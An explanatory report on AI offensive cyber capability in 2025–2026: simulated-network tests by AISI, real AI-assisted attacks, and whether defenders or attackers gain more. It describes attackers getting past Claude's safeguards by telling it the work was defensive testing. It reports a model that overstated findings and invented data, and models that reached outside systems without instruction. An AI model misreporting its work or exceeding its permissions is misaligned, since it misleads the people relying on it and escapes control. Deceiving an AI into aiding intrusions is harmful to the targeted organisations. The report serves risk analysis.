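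Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers that come before the industrial equipment, so AISI cautioned that the test gave little evidence of the model's skill with the equipment itself.

Later testing went better. According to Help Net Security, this round produced the 6 successes in 10 attempts mentioned earlier, and Mythos Preview also finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. The improvement from three successes to six could be due to chance. If a model's true success rate were 45% in both rounds, two sets of ten attempts would quite often differ by that much.

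All these results depend on favourable conditions. AISI told the models to attack and gave them network access at the start. The ranges contained deliberate weaknesses but no security staff or defensive software, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The size of the task is also uncertain, since AISI estimated in its April post that a human would need 20 hours for the 32 steps, instead of 14.

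Adding a defender that responds to attacks can make a range more realistic. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes a design in which one AI agent attacks a network while another defends it. The attacker knows the address of its entry point but has no map of the systems behind it.

### An open-weight model catches up, partly

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, so for a few months only a small number of users had a model that could complete such an attack. On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and planned to publish the model's parameters by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model together before the parameters came out.

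*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 performed "significantly below the most recent frontier cyber-capable models", both at building exploits and on the simulated company network. But it did finish The Last Ones once in ten attempts, again with initial access, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. That one success shows that the model can do it, but is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

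Kimi K3 was released a little over three months after Mythos Preview was announced. AISI had estimated the lag at 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. In July 2026, it reported a shorter lag after testing two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The lag is shorter when measured by whether a model ever succeeds than by how often it succeeds. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* finds that the remaining difference is mostly in reliability over long operations, and less in basic security knowledge.

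Kimi K3's result reflects ordinary use more closely, in one respect, than the results of American models tested with their protections removed. Kimi K3's safeguards blocked neither exploit building nor offensive operations, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, so the testers measured roughly what anyone who downloaded the model would get.

### Zero Energy

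By the summer of 2026, AISI needed a much harder test. It spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

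Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route to the goal. AISI had built a chain of weaknesses into the earlier ranges, so a solution certainly existed. The builders of Zero Energy tried to follow good practice, so a model could only get through by exploiting something they had overlooked, which is much closer to attacking a real company.

AISI published the results on 1 December 2026, in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It tested three OpenAI models.

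| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra stopped early because of an unrelated fault in the testing equipment. Both Astra models cost between $10 and $11 an hour, so the newer one was cheaper almost entirely because it finished sooner.

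Many headlines used the time from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run took about three times as long. Some coverage also compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time to build a test with the time to pass it, not AI attackers with human ones.

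CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's statement that the models "autonomously conducted original and experimental security research" to get through. They formed hypotheses about the network, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools when existing ones didn't suffice. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before.

This is a little less surprising given the earlier ranges, where a model that knew the standard techniques could follow a planted route to the end. Models had less reason to do original research there, so its absence isn't good evidence that older models were incapable of it. Mythos Preview had already devised a browser exploit that experts had dismissed as too complicated. Zero Energy adds evidence that models can do such research in the middle of a long attack, without a person choosing the problem.

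#### The conditions of the test

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before its release, with its safeguards against hacking switched off. The results therefore measure the model's capabilities rather than what a member of the public could get it to do. AISI believes the results support OpenAI's decision to rate the model "Critical", the top tier of OpenAI's risk scale.

Zero Energy had automated security controls but nobody watching them, so a model could work for 15 hours or more without a person investigating an odd login or disconnecting a machine. Thesis9 notes that the test therefore can't show whether a model would avoid detection, keep its access or cause real damage on a live network. The lack of human monitoring is probably the test's most important limit, because the typical run was long enough to give a competent security team several chances to intervene.

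AISI also misconfigured the range, giving the models access to more internal systems at the start than it had intended. The models had no login credentials, but they were in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. So the experiment provides a good deal of evidence about how well they can move through a fairly secure network, and much less about how well they can get into one from outside. The next version will test the two starting points separately.

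Other simplifications made the test easier in some ways and harder in others. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but fewer mistakes to exploit. They also had no internet access, which a real attacker would have.

The 12 successes also all came on the same network. With 12 successes in 12 runs, the model's true success rate on Zero Energy is probably at least 74%, but its success rate across similarly secured networks could be lower. If the builders overlooked one important weakness, every run could have depended on it.

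Even with those reservations, the models did much better than AISI had expected. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that they "blew through" the tests and that AISI had expected the range to "hold for a lot longer", Constantin reports. AISI says it has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year and sees no evidence that the acceleration is slowing. It describes the results as a floor for the models' abilities, which is reasonable because both Astra models solved every run they completed, and a test can't measure ability beyond what its maximum score requires.

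The NCSC responded the same day with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The title supports the disputed view that capabilities improve in jumps rather than gradually.

### Is going from none to all emergence?

The ability may count as emergent in the sense that Wei and colleagues used in 2022, because the weaker model lacked it, the stronger ones had it, and AISI had not predicted when it would appear. It is much harder to say whether the underlying skill changed abruptly.

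The results from The Last Ones are easier to interpret because AISI counted steps as well as completed attacks. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview averaged 22, an increase of about 40%. Opus 4.6 completed the attack in none of its attempts, while Mythos Preview completed it in 3 in 10. This jump in completed attacks results largely from the all-or-nothing score, much as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect.

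For Zero Energy, the best substitute is a different set of tests on two of the same models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on two benchmarks. FrontierCyber uses real software and hardware, and CyScenarioBench tests whole attacks that require planning and recovery from failure.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
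| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

These are very large gains for one step between models, but only the easy tasks show anything like a jump, and GPT-5.6 Sol was already fairly capable. It did slightly better on hard tasks than on easy ones, so the difficulty labels can't be very precise. On CyScenarioBench, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% at the end of 2025, and the first successes came early in 2026. A model that had scored 27% on complete attack scenarios then scored 0% on Zero Energy, and its successor scored 59% on the scenarios and 100% on Zero Energy. This suggests that skill grew strongly and fairly continuously, and passed the level that one particular network required.

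The results in Zero Energy are consistent with this explanation. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 attempts, its zero successes could reflect a true success rate as high as about 26%, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes could reflect one as low as 74%. If the steps of an attack are independent, going from 26% to 74% requires cutting the failure rate per step by a little more than a factor of four, however many steps there are. That would be about two doublings of the time horizon, or seven to eight months of progress at the latest pace METR has measured. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so even this change implies progress at about twice that pace, but it doesn't require a new kind of ability. The results are also compatible with true rates of 1% and 99%, which would imply a far bigger change.

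A limit on time or tokens could produce the same result. GPT-6 Astra took 2.8 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra. A model that took 2.8 times as long as GPT-6 Astra would need almost 120 hours, so a tester who stopped it after 100 hours would record a failure every time. Thesis9 reports that AISI cautioned that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

The case for a real threshold depends on whether getting through Zero Energy required original research. If it did, a model that only applies known techniques would get stuck at the same place in every run, however long it ran and however reliable it was. The logs of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed runs would be good evidence of whether this happened. Failures at many different points in the network would suggest unreliability. If every run stopped at the same obstacle, and both Astra models got past it by experimenting,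 the case for a new ability would be considerably stronger.

Measuring partial progress would also help, but it is harder on this range than on the older ones because there is no planted route, and so no agreed list of steps to count. AISI could instead record how much of the network a model controls after each hour, or how many tokens it needs to reach certain systems, and plot the results for all three models.

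Testing models in between would be even more informative. GPT-6.2 Sol is an obvious candidate, since OpenAI sells Sol as a cheaper line than Astra and the published comparison includes only the older Sol. OpenAI could also supply copies of GPT-6 Astra saved during training, as the researchers who studied Pythia did with much smaller models. If success rates rose through 20%, 50% and 80% across those copies, the jump in the published table would reflect which models AISI chose to test. If they went from near zero to near 100% between two neighbouring copies while other scores barely moved, the model itself would have changed more abruptly.

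At the Astra models' median costs, a dozen runs would total $2,000 to $5,000, so testing more models would be fairly cheap. Adding more networks would be harder. Zero Energy took five months to build, and two of the first models AISI tested on it solved it.

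## What do real attacks show so far?

If better models have made cyberattacks more harmful, records of real attacks should show at least one of four changes: attacks are faster, attacks are more frequent, people with little skill carry out attacks that used to take experts, or attackers do things that nobody could do before.

Attributing any such change to AI also requires evidence, because attacks were increasing before any model was known to have run one. Britain's NCSC dealt with 204 "nationally significant" attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*. Anthropic detected the first reported campaign run largely by an AI model in September 2025.

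Neither the victim nor the AI developer sees the whole of an attack. The victim sees requests arriving on its network, but a request from an AI agent can look just like one from an ordinary script. A developer such as Anthropic sees what attackers ask its model to do, but not what they do elsewhere. If attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer sees nothing. Claims about AI's part in an attack are therefore usually inferences, and some are much better supported by evidence than others.

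### Faster attacks

The best-documented case is in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, the company found a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into "a handful" of them.

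The group had built a harness that split each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to copies of Claude, which were falsely told that the work was defensive testing. Claude explored the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by value. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the first use of an exploit and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

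Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but it is unclear what this percentage measures. By working time, the human share in that example was about 3 or 4%, not the 10 to 20% that the estimate implies. Anthropic based its estimate on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity. At its peak the group made thousands of requests, several every second, which is faster than anyone could type. This is good evidence of automation, but the exact division of labour is less certain because Anthropic sees only what passes through its own model. The total wouldn't include hours that people spent building the harness or studying the stolen files.

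The model also often overstated what it had found and occasionally invented data. Some of the passwords it reported didn't work, and some of its "critical discoveries" were public information. The operators had to check every result, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle is probably smaller now, given how reliably the newest models got through AISI's simulated networks.

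Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces that other security teams could check for in their own records, so outsiders have to take most of the account on trust. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) accept the account in *Sovereign by necessity?* but are wary of developers' motives. They argue that AI companies need enormous investment and mix product releases with announcements about danger that could count as "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt". That is a fair reason for caution, though Anthropic was also admitting that spies had successfully used its product.

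According to Woodward and Rogoyski, independent analysts stressed that the attackers' tools were unsophisticated and mostly open source. The orchestration and the volume of the attacks were new. The campaign is therefore good evidence that a model can let a few people attack many organisations at once, but it provides little evidence about whether a model can defeat strong defences.

A ransomware case from July 2026 gives a more direct measurement of speed. (Ransomware makes a victim's data unusable until the victim pays.) An AI agent rewrote its exploit code in 31 seconds and continued the attack, which the security company Sysdig discovered and named JadePuffer, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026). At that speed, the agent could rewrite its code about 19 times in the ten minutes a defender might take to investigate an alert.

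As far as the public record shows, people still direct these attacks. The NCSC had judged that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely up to 2027 and that skilled attackers would need to stay involved. Models have since completed whole simulated intrusions alone. But ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) reports that people still chose the targets and supervised the tools in the attacks the FBI described in December 2026.

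### More attacks

For most of 2026, officials expected a rise in attacks that they couldn't yet see. The NCSC had been handling about four nationally significant incidents a week since October 2025, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). In late September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported much the same on 3 November.

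Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

These statements don't necessarily contradict each other. AI-assisted attacks could have risen steeply from a small base without much effect on the total, or attackers could have switched to AI for attacks they would have carried out anyway. The change may also have begun in September without the agency recognising it until November. The agency gave no numbers, so outsiders can't tell which of these happened.

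The NCSC identified the kind of software the attackers used, which makes its claim about AI more convincing than if it had relied on the speed of the attacks. It blamed "agentic offensive frameworks", which developers built for authorised security testing and attackers have taken over. The most prominent is Artex, which was reportedly behind an October intrusion at the European Commission.

#### Japan's 830 reports

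Japan has published actual counts. Companies there must report personal information leaks to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering them. The table combines figures from Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) and Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

| Period | Reports of unauthorised access | Average per day |
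|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6.3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate in early October was five times September's and fifteen times the previous year's. The counts exclude financial and telecommunications firms, so the real total was higher.

But one successful attack can lead to many reports, because many companies store customer data with the same outside services. On 13 November, an attack on KARTE, a service run by the company Plaid, caused breaches at about 2,200 companies, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each of them filed a report, the attack would produce more reports than the commission received from April to mid-October. A few attacks of this kind could explain much of October's jump.

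Attackers seem to have turned to these shared services. The firm MM Research Institute counted fewer than ten breaches a month at business cloud providers until the summer, and 52 in November, out of 237 breaches of all kinds. Its count is evidently much narrower than the commission's. The shift to shared services would raise the number of victims even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

The evidence that AI was responsible is thin. Nippon.com's article first describes many of the attacks as "powered by AI tools", but later says only that many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of attackers using such tools, and it cites no data on AI's role. Xinhua did not mention AI. News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* referred to "possible use" of Chinese-developed AI and cited experts who blamed slow decisions inside Japanese organisations for letting the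 damage spread. The timing is suggestive, since the surge came as Britain was seeing more AI-assisted attacks. The case would be more persuasive if the commission published how many of the 830 reports involved a known AI tool.

#### The FBI's warning

On 5 December, the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government and Private Sector* (2026) that attackers had used AI in campaigns around the world since at least October, against critical infrastructure, governments and law enforcement. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) The FBI named no victims or culprits and announced no arrests, as Skinner (2026) noted in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. Earlier that week, CISA, the US civilian cyber security agency, had said that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving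 automated AI tools. Both agencies confirmed that such attacks are happening, but neither gave a count, so their statements don't show how common the attacks are.

The FBI explained more fully than most how it recognises AI use in attacks. It looks for very fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests, immediate use of newly discovered passwords, and traces particular to Artex. It drew these signs from victims' reports and its own investigations.

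Investigators who rely on such signs can blame AI too often or miss its use. Ordinary attack scripts are also fast, so speed alone doesn't show that AI was involved. Attackers can also disguise the traces of a tool, as the FBI warned. Careful attackers are the most likely to do this, so careless attackers are probably overrepresented in the known cases.

#### Other signs of a rise

Broader statistics also don't show whether AI is helping attackers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reports that 31% of breaches in data from the telecoms company Verizon began with an exploited vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier, and that this overtook stolen passwords as the most common way in. The share would rise if AI were helping attackers find and use flaws, but it would also rise if attackers stole fewer passwords, and the figures don't record who used AI.

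Within about a week in November 2026, technology failures disrupted Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA. These failures probably weren't attacks, though many people suspected they were. The Trump administration reported "zero" indication that they were linked or that criminals had caused them (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). They appeared to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. AI may have contributed indirectly, since companies were hurrying to patch flaws that AI had found. Around the same time, a real attack breached an unclassified CIA system, which probably made the other failures look more suspicious.

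### Less skilled attackers

The espionage campaign is poor evidence that AI helps beginners, because a well-funded, state-sponsored group ran it. JadePuffer fits the idea better. Crystal Morin of Sysdig told Axios that someone with "no ransomware skills whatsoever" could potentially carry out the same kind of operation.

The attack also had faults that an experienced criminal would probably have avoided. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, pointed out that the model may have made up the bitcoin address for the ransom, and that the attacker had not encrypted the data in a way that allowed anyone to recover it. If so, the attacker couldn't collect a ransom and the victim couldn't get the data back. A lack of skill used to stop some people from carrying out attacks. AI can now replace some of that skill, but not yet all of the skill needed to make the damage reversible.

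Anthropic looked for patterns in 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in how well they organise models and tools into a working operation, and no longer in technical skill. In the past, an attacker who used many advanced techniques was probably an expert. Now that a model can supply those techniques, using many of them is weaker evidence of expertise.

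This is useful evidence about how attackers work, but it comes only from people Anthropic caught. Skilled attackers may be better at avoiding detection, or may prefer open-weight models that nobody monitors. The data also can't show what the same people would have managed without AI.

Artex illustrates how easily such tools can spread. Its developers released it as open-source software in July 2026, and attackers were abusing it by August. It disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but people already had copies. ThreatRoundup reports that a search of internet scans up to 24 November found 8,427 exposed Artex control pages, about 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and professional testers, so this isn't a count of attackers. The FBI has linked the tool to criminals and state-sponsored groups, which means its users aren't necessarily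 beginners.

Arrests would provide much better evidence. Investigators could compare what suspects did with what they knew how to do, and see from the suspects' records which decisions the model made. Until then, the claim that AI has produced a wave of unskilled attackers rests mainly on what the tools make possible.

### New kinds of attack

In November, the NCSC wrote in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026) that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that the agents' tools gave attackers nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had already said that the danger was growing because attackers can now find long-tolerated weaknesses on an enormous scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us".

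This matches the agency's earlier forecast that, up to 2027, AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing techniques "rather than creating novel threat vectors", as quoted in ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*. In its 2026 annual review, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (NCSC, 2026), the agency likewise expects AI to change attackers' speed, scale and efficiency much more than their goals.

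Old attack techniques can do new damage when they become cheap to use. According to the NCSC, AI agents search more thoroughly than people, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run, largely because attackers can combine free harnesses with cheap open models or illegally resold access. Agents can now find a forgotten password in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave attackers a foothold for later use.

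The FBI says that AI-assisted attackers quickly combine several minor configuration mistakes to gain control of a system, much as Mythos Preview did with minor software flaws.

Real attackers therefore don't seem to be using the full capabilities of the best models. Mythos Preview built a browser exploit that experts had thought too complicated, and GPT-6.2 Astra did original research inside a simulated network, but nobody has publicly reported criminals doing either. One likely reason is that the cheap models attackers have are weaker. Another is that attackers don't need original research while so many systems have ordinary weaknesses. The record may also be biased. The NCSC found that current AI-assisted attacks are noisy and easy to detect, but investigators are most likely to miss quiet attacks through unknown flaws.

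#### The Binance theft

The largest theft of 2026 shows how readily people blame AI. In late October, North Korean hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, said, "AI is just making hacking so much easier now" (24/7 Wall St., *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026).

According to Binance's own investigation, the operation began in June. The hackers used a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement to get into two engineers' computers, and eventually drained the money through a third engineer's computer. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, reviewed the steps in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* and concluded that, with one exception, "none of it required a model".

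Segal's point is about what the attackers needed, and they may still have used AI to write messages or code, as many people now do at work. The public account couldn't rule that out. But if hackers could have carried out the same theft in 2022, the fact that it happened is weak evidence that better models caused it.

The exception was one of Binance's internal AI tools, which the attackers used on 20 October to help reach two more engineers' computers. Segal, whose company developed a system for detecting suspicious activity during Zoom calls, called this the first large incident in which the public record gives reason to ask what hackers can do with a victim's AI. If he is right, this is a new kind of attack that depends less on how capable the attackers' model is than on what companies allow their own models to do.

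In several security tests in 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real outside systems without being told to, so the danger does not always come from a malicious user.

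## What limits the risk, and do defenders gain as much as attackers?

AISI measured what GPT-6.2 Astra could do with its safeguards switched off, on a network that nobody was watching. An ability like that harms people only if someone wants to use it, gets access to a suitable model, pays for the attempts and finds a weak enough target. Roughly,

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success

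Better models make cyberattacks more likely to succeed, and cheaper ones increase the number of attempts. But restricting access to models reduces the number of attempts, patching makes attacks less likely to succeed, and good backups reduce the damage. Capability can therefore rise for a while without much change in harm, which is roughly what British officials reported for most of 2026. Defenders can also use the same models, and some got access to the best ones first.

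### 271 flaws in one browser release

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and offered it to a fairly small number of organisations through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. SecurityWeek lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation among the members. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also received an early version.

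Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with Claude Mythos Preview, according to a Mozilla announcement quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026). Opus 4.6 had led to 22 such fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low, according to *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, daily.dev's summary of a later Mozilla post. Mozilla's April releases fixed 423 security bugs in all, so 152 came from other sources.

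A reader of Schneier's blog objected that the Firefox 150 release notes credit Claude with only three bugs, one of them high severity, rather than 271. The two counts probably measure different things, because Mozilla often groups many memory errors under a single public entry. But the 271 figure is Mozilla's own count, and an attacker may not be able to use a flaw that Mozilla rates as high severity without combining it with others.

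Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how quickly AI bug reports improved. A few months earlier, open-source projects saw them mainly as "unwanted slop". Anyone could easily ask a model to find a "problem", and a maintainer then had to spend hours showing that it wasn't one. Mozilla avoided this by building a harness that ran many jobs in parallel, each aimed at a particular part of the code, and that also covered removing duplicates, judging severity, patching and release. Mozilla also plans to scan new patches automatically, which could catch some flaws before they reach users.

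### The case that defenders win in the long run

Mozilla's announcement says that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." The argument depends on a program having a limited number of flaws. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, called them "finite" and said defenders can "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. When Mozilla fixes a flaw, the fix reaches every user who updates, and an attacker who relied on that flaw has to find another. Holley also said that Mozilla had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. If that remains true, better models will find the remaining flaws faster without revealing endless new kinds.

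Fixing some of a program's flaws also removes a larger share of the possible attacks that combine several of them. The program in the earlier example had 40 minor flaws, which could form 9,880 groups of three. If its developers fix 28 of the flaws, the remaining 12 can form only 220 groups, so fixing 70% of the flaws removes about 98% of the possible chains.

People who make this argument often add that defenders have the source code. That is an advantage for a company that keeps its code private, although models are getting good at working out what a program does without seeing its code. The developers of Firefox, Linux and PHP don't have this advantage because anyone can read their code, but unlike attackers, they can change the program for everyone.

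The idea of a limited supply of flaws is harder to test. In November, OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra tuned for security work, had found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical*, 2026). Mythos Preview had evidently not found every flaw. The drop from 180 to 81 might mean flaws are running out, but the two companies used different models and may have searched with very different effort. Firefox's developers had also written seven months of new code.

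Mozilla could better estimate the total number of flaws by running the newer model on Firefox 149, the last version before the 271 fixes. Suppose one search finds 100 flaws and a second finds 80, with 40 found by both. The second search found 40% of the flaws the first one found. If the searches are independent, it probably found about 40% of all the flaws, so the total is about 200. If only four flaws overlap, the total is about 2,000. Similar models tend to find the same easy flaws, so the true number would probably be higher than the estimate.

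New code is the main long-term threat to the argument. A program has a finite number of flaws at any moment, but developers can add new ones as quickly as they remove old ones. Another of Schneier's readers quotes a warning from Mozilla that as AI writes more software, programs may become too complicated for people to understand, and their bugs may become more complex faster than models get better at finding them.

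### A patch starts a race

Schneier agrees that the technology favours defenders, "assuming the defenders can patch" and get the patches to users quickly. Both have become harder because there are so many patches. The Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, and major suppliers now fix hundreds in one update, according to a November speech by the NCSC's chief executive that Martin reported.

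A patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Turning that information into an exploit used to take skill and time. Bot Mutiny, citing OpenAI's announcement, reports that GPT-6 Cyber built working exploits for 948 of 1,724 known Linux vulnerabilities, while GPT-5.6 Sol built 166 with the same harness. Users remain exposed to these vulnerabilities until they install the fixes.

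Suppose that a share s of computers never get a patch, and that half of the rest get it every h days. If attacks begin t days after the patch comes out, the share still exposed is

s + (1 − s) × 2^(−t/h)

The table assumes that 5% of computers never get the patch.

| Attacks begin after | Half of the other computers patched every | Share still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 7 days | 10% |
| 2 days | 7 days | 83% |
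| 2 days | 12 hours | 11% |

If attackers speed up and defenders don't, attackers can reach about eight times as many computers. Defenders can undo almost all of that increase by patching within hours, but in this example faster patching doesn't help the last 5% of computers. Those are often old systems whose makers no longer support them, or machines that nobody dares to restart. The NCSC blames much of this problem on underinvestment, warning in *Cyber chief* (2026) that "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations with longstanding weaknesses that AI can now uncover and exploit.

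Firefox is close to the best case for defenders. One organisation controls the code, has the money and staff to repair it, and can send updates directly to most users. Firefox is therefore weak evidence of how well defenders would do at a hospital that depends on a fifteen-year-old scanner.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP, and each site's owner or hosting company has to install PHP updates. In October 2026, security researchers told PHP's developers about two critical flaws they had found in audits using OpenAI and Google models. The developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*.

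But word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*, from December, the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. This kept out attackers, but also some legitimate visitors.

SC Media UK reported at the time that, by 26 October, attackers had successfully attacked decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass exploitation. The attacks on the decoys show that working exploits existed within five days of the patch, but because the decoys were set up to be easy targets, they don't show how many real sites an attacker could have broken into.

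If 5% of affected sites never patched and the number of other unpatched sites halved each week, about 63% of all affected sites would still have been exposed after those five days. The publicity probably made owners patch much faster than that, so the leak may have helped defenders as well as attackers.

Defenders did well at the first stage because the flaws were reported by people who wanted them fixed. If criminals had found the flaws first, there would have been no patch and perhaps no warning. After the flaws were reported, the outcome depended on who kept the secret and how fast thousands of site owners acted. A model that is better at finding flaws doesn't help with either.

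### Why an agent can attack more freely than it can defend

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". According to Martin's summary of his reasons, an attacker's agent gets a clear signal when it succeeds, such as when an exploit works, and automated tools need that kind of signal. A defender's agent often doesn't get one, because a quiet network may be secure or may contain an unnoticed intruder.

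Mistakes also hurt defenders more than attackers. If an attack fails, the attacker usually tries again. A defender works on the live system, so a patch that breaks remote access or a firewall rule that blocks an important service can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it, which removes much of the speed that makes agents useful.

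This argument is strong for running a network but weaker for repairing software, because a developer can test a patch on a copy of the program as often as necessary. Mozilla's harness depended on such testing. Software makers may therefore gain at least about as much from AI as attackers do, while the people who operate the software gain less. Operators can still automate some tasks safely. Chismon suggests starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat reports, and judging other uses by their reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By those criteria, an agent probably wouldn't need approval to disconnect one employee's laptop, but would need it to shut down a payment system.

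### What "High" and "Critical" mean

AI developers also try to keep attackers from using their best models at all. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets capability thresholds in advance, which the company uses to decide how strict to be. The framework covers severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's threshold for catastrophic risk is far lower, at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or a billion dollars in damage.

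A model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It could do so by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model reaches "Critical" if, with tools, it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-days of all severity levels and build working exploits for them, in many well-protected critical systems, without human intervention.
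- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from beginning to end, given only a general goal.

OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release, because someone could steal the model or the model could attack something during training.

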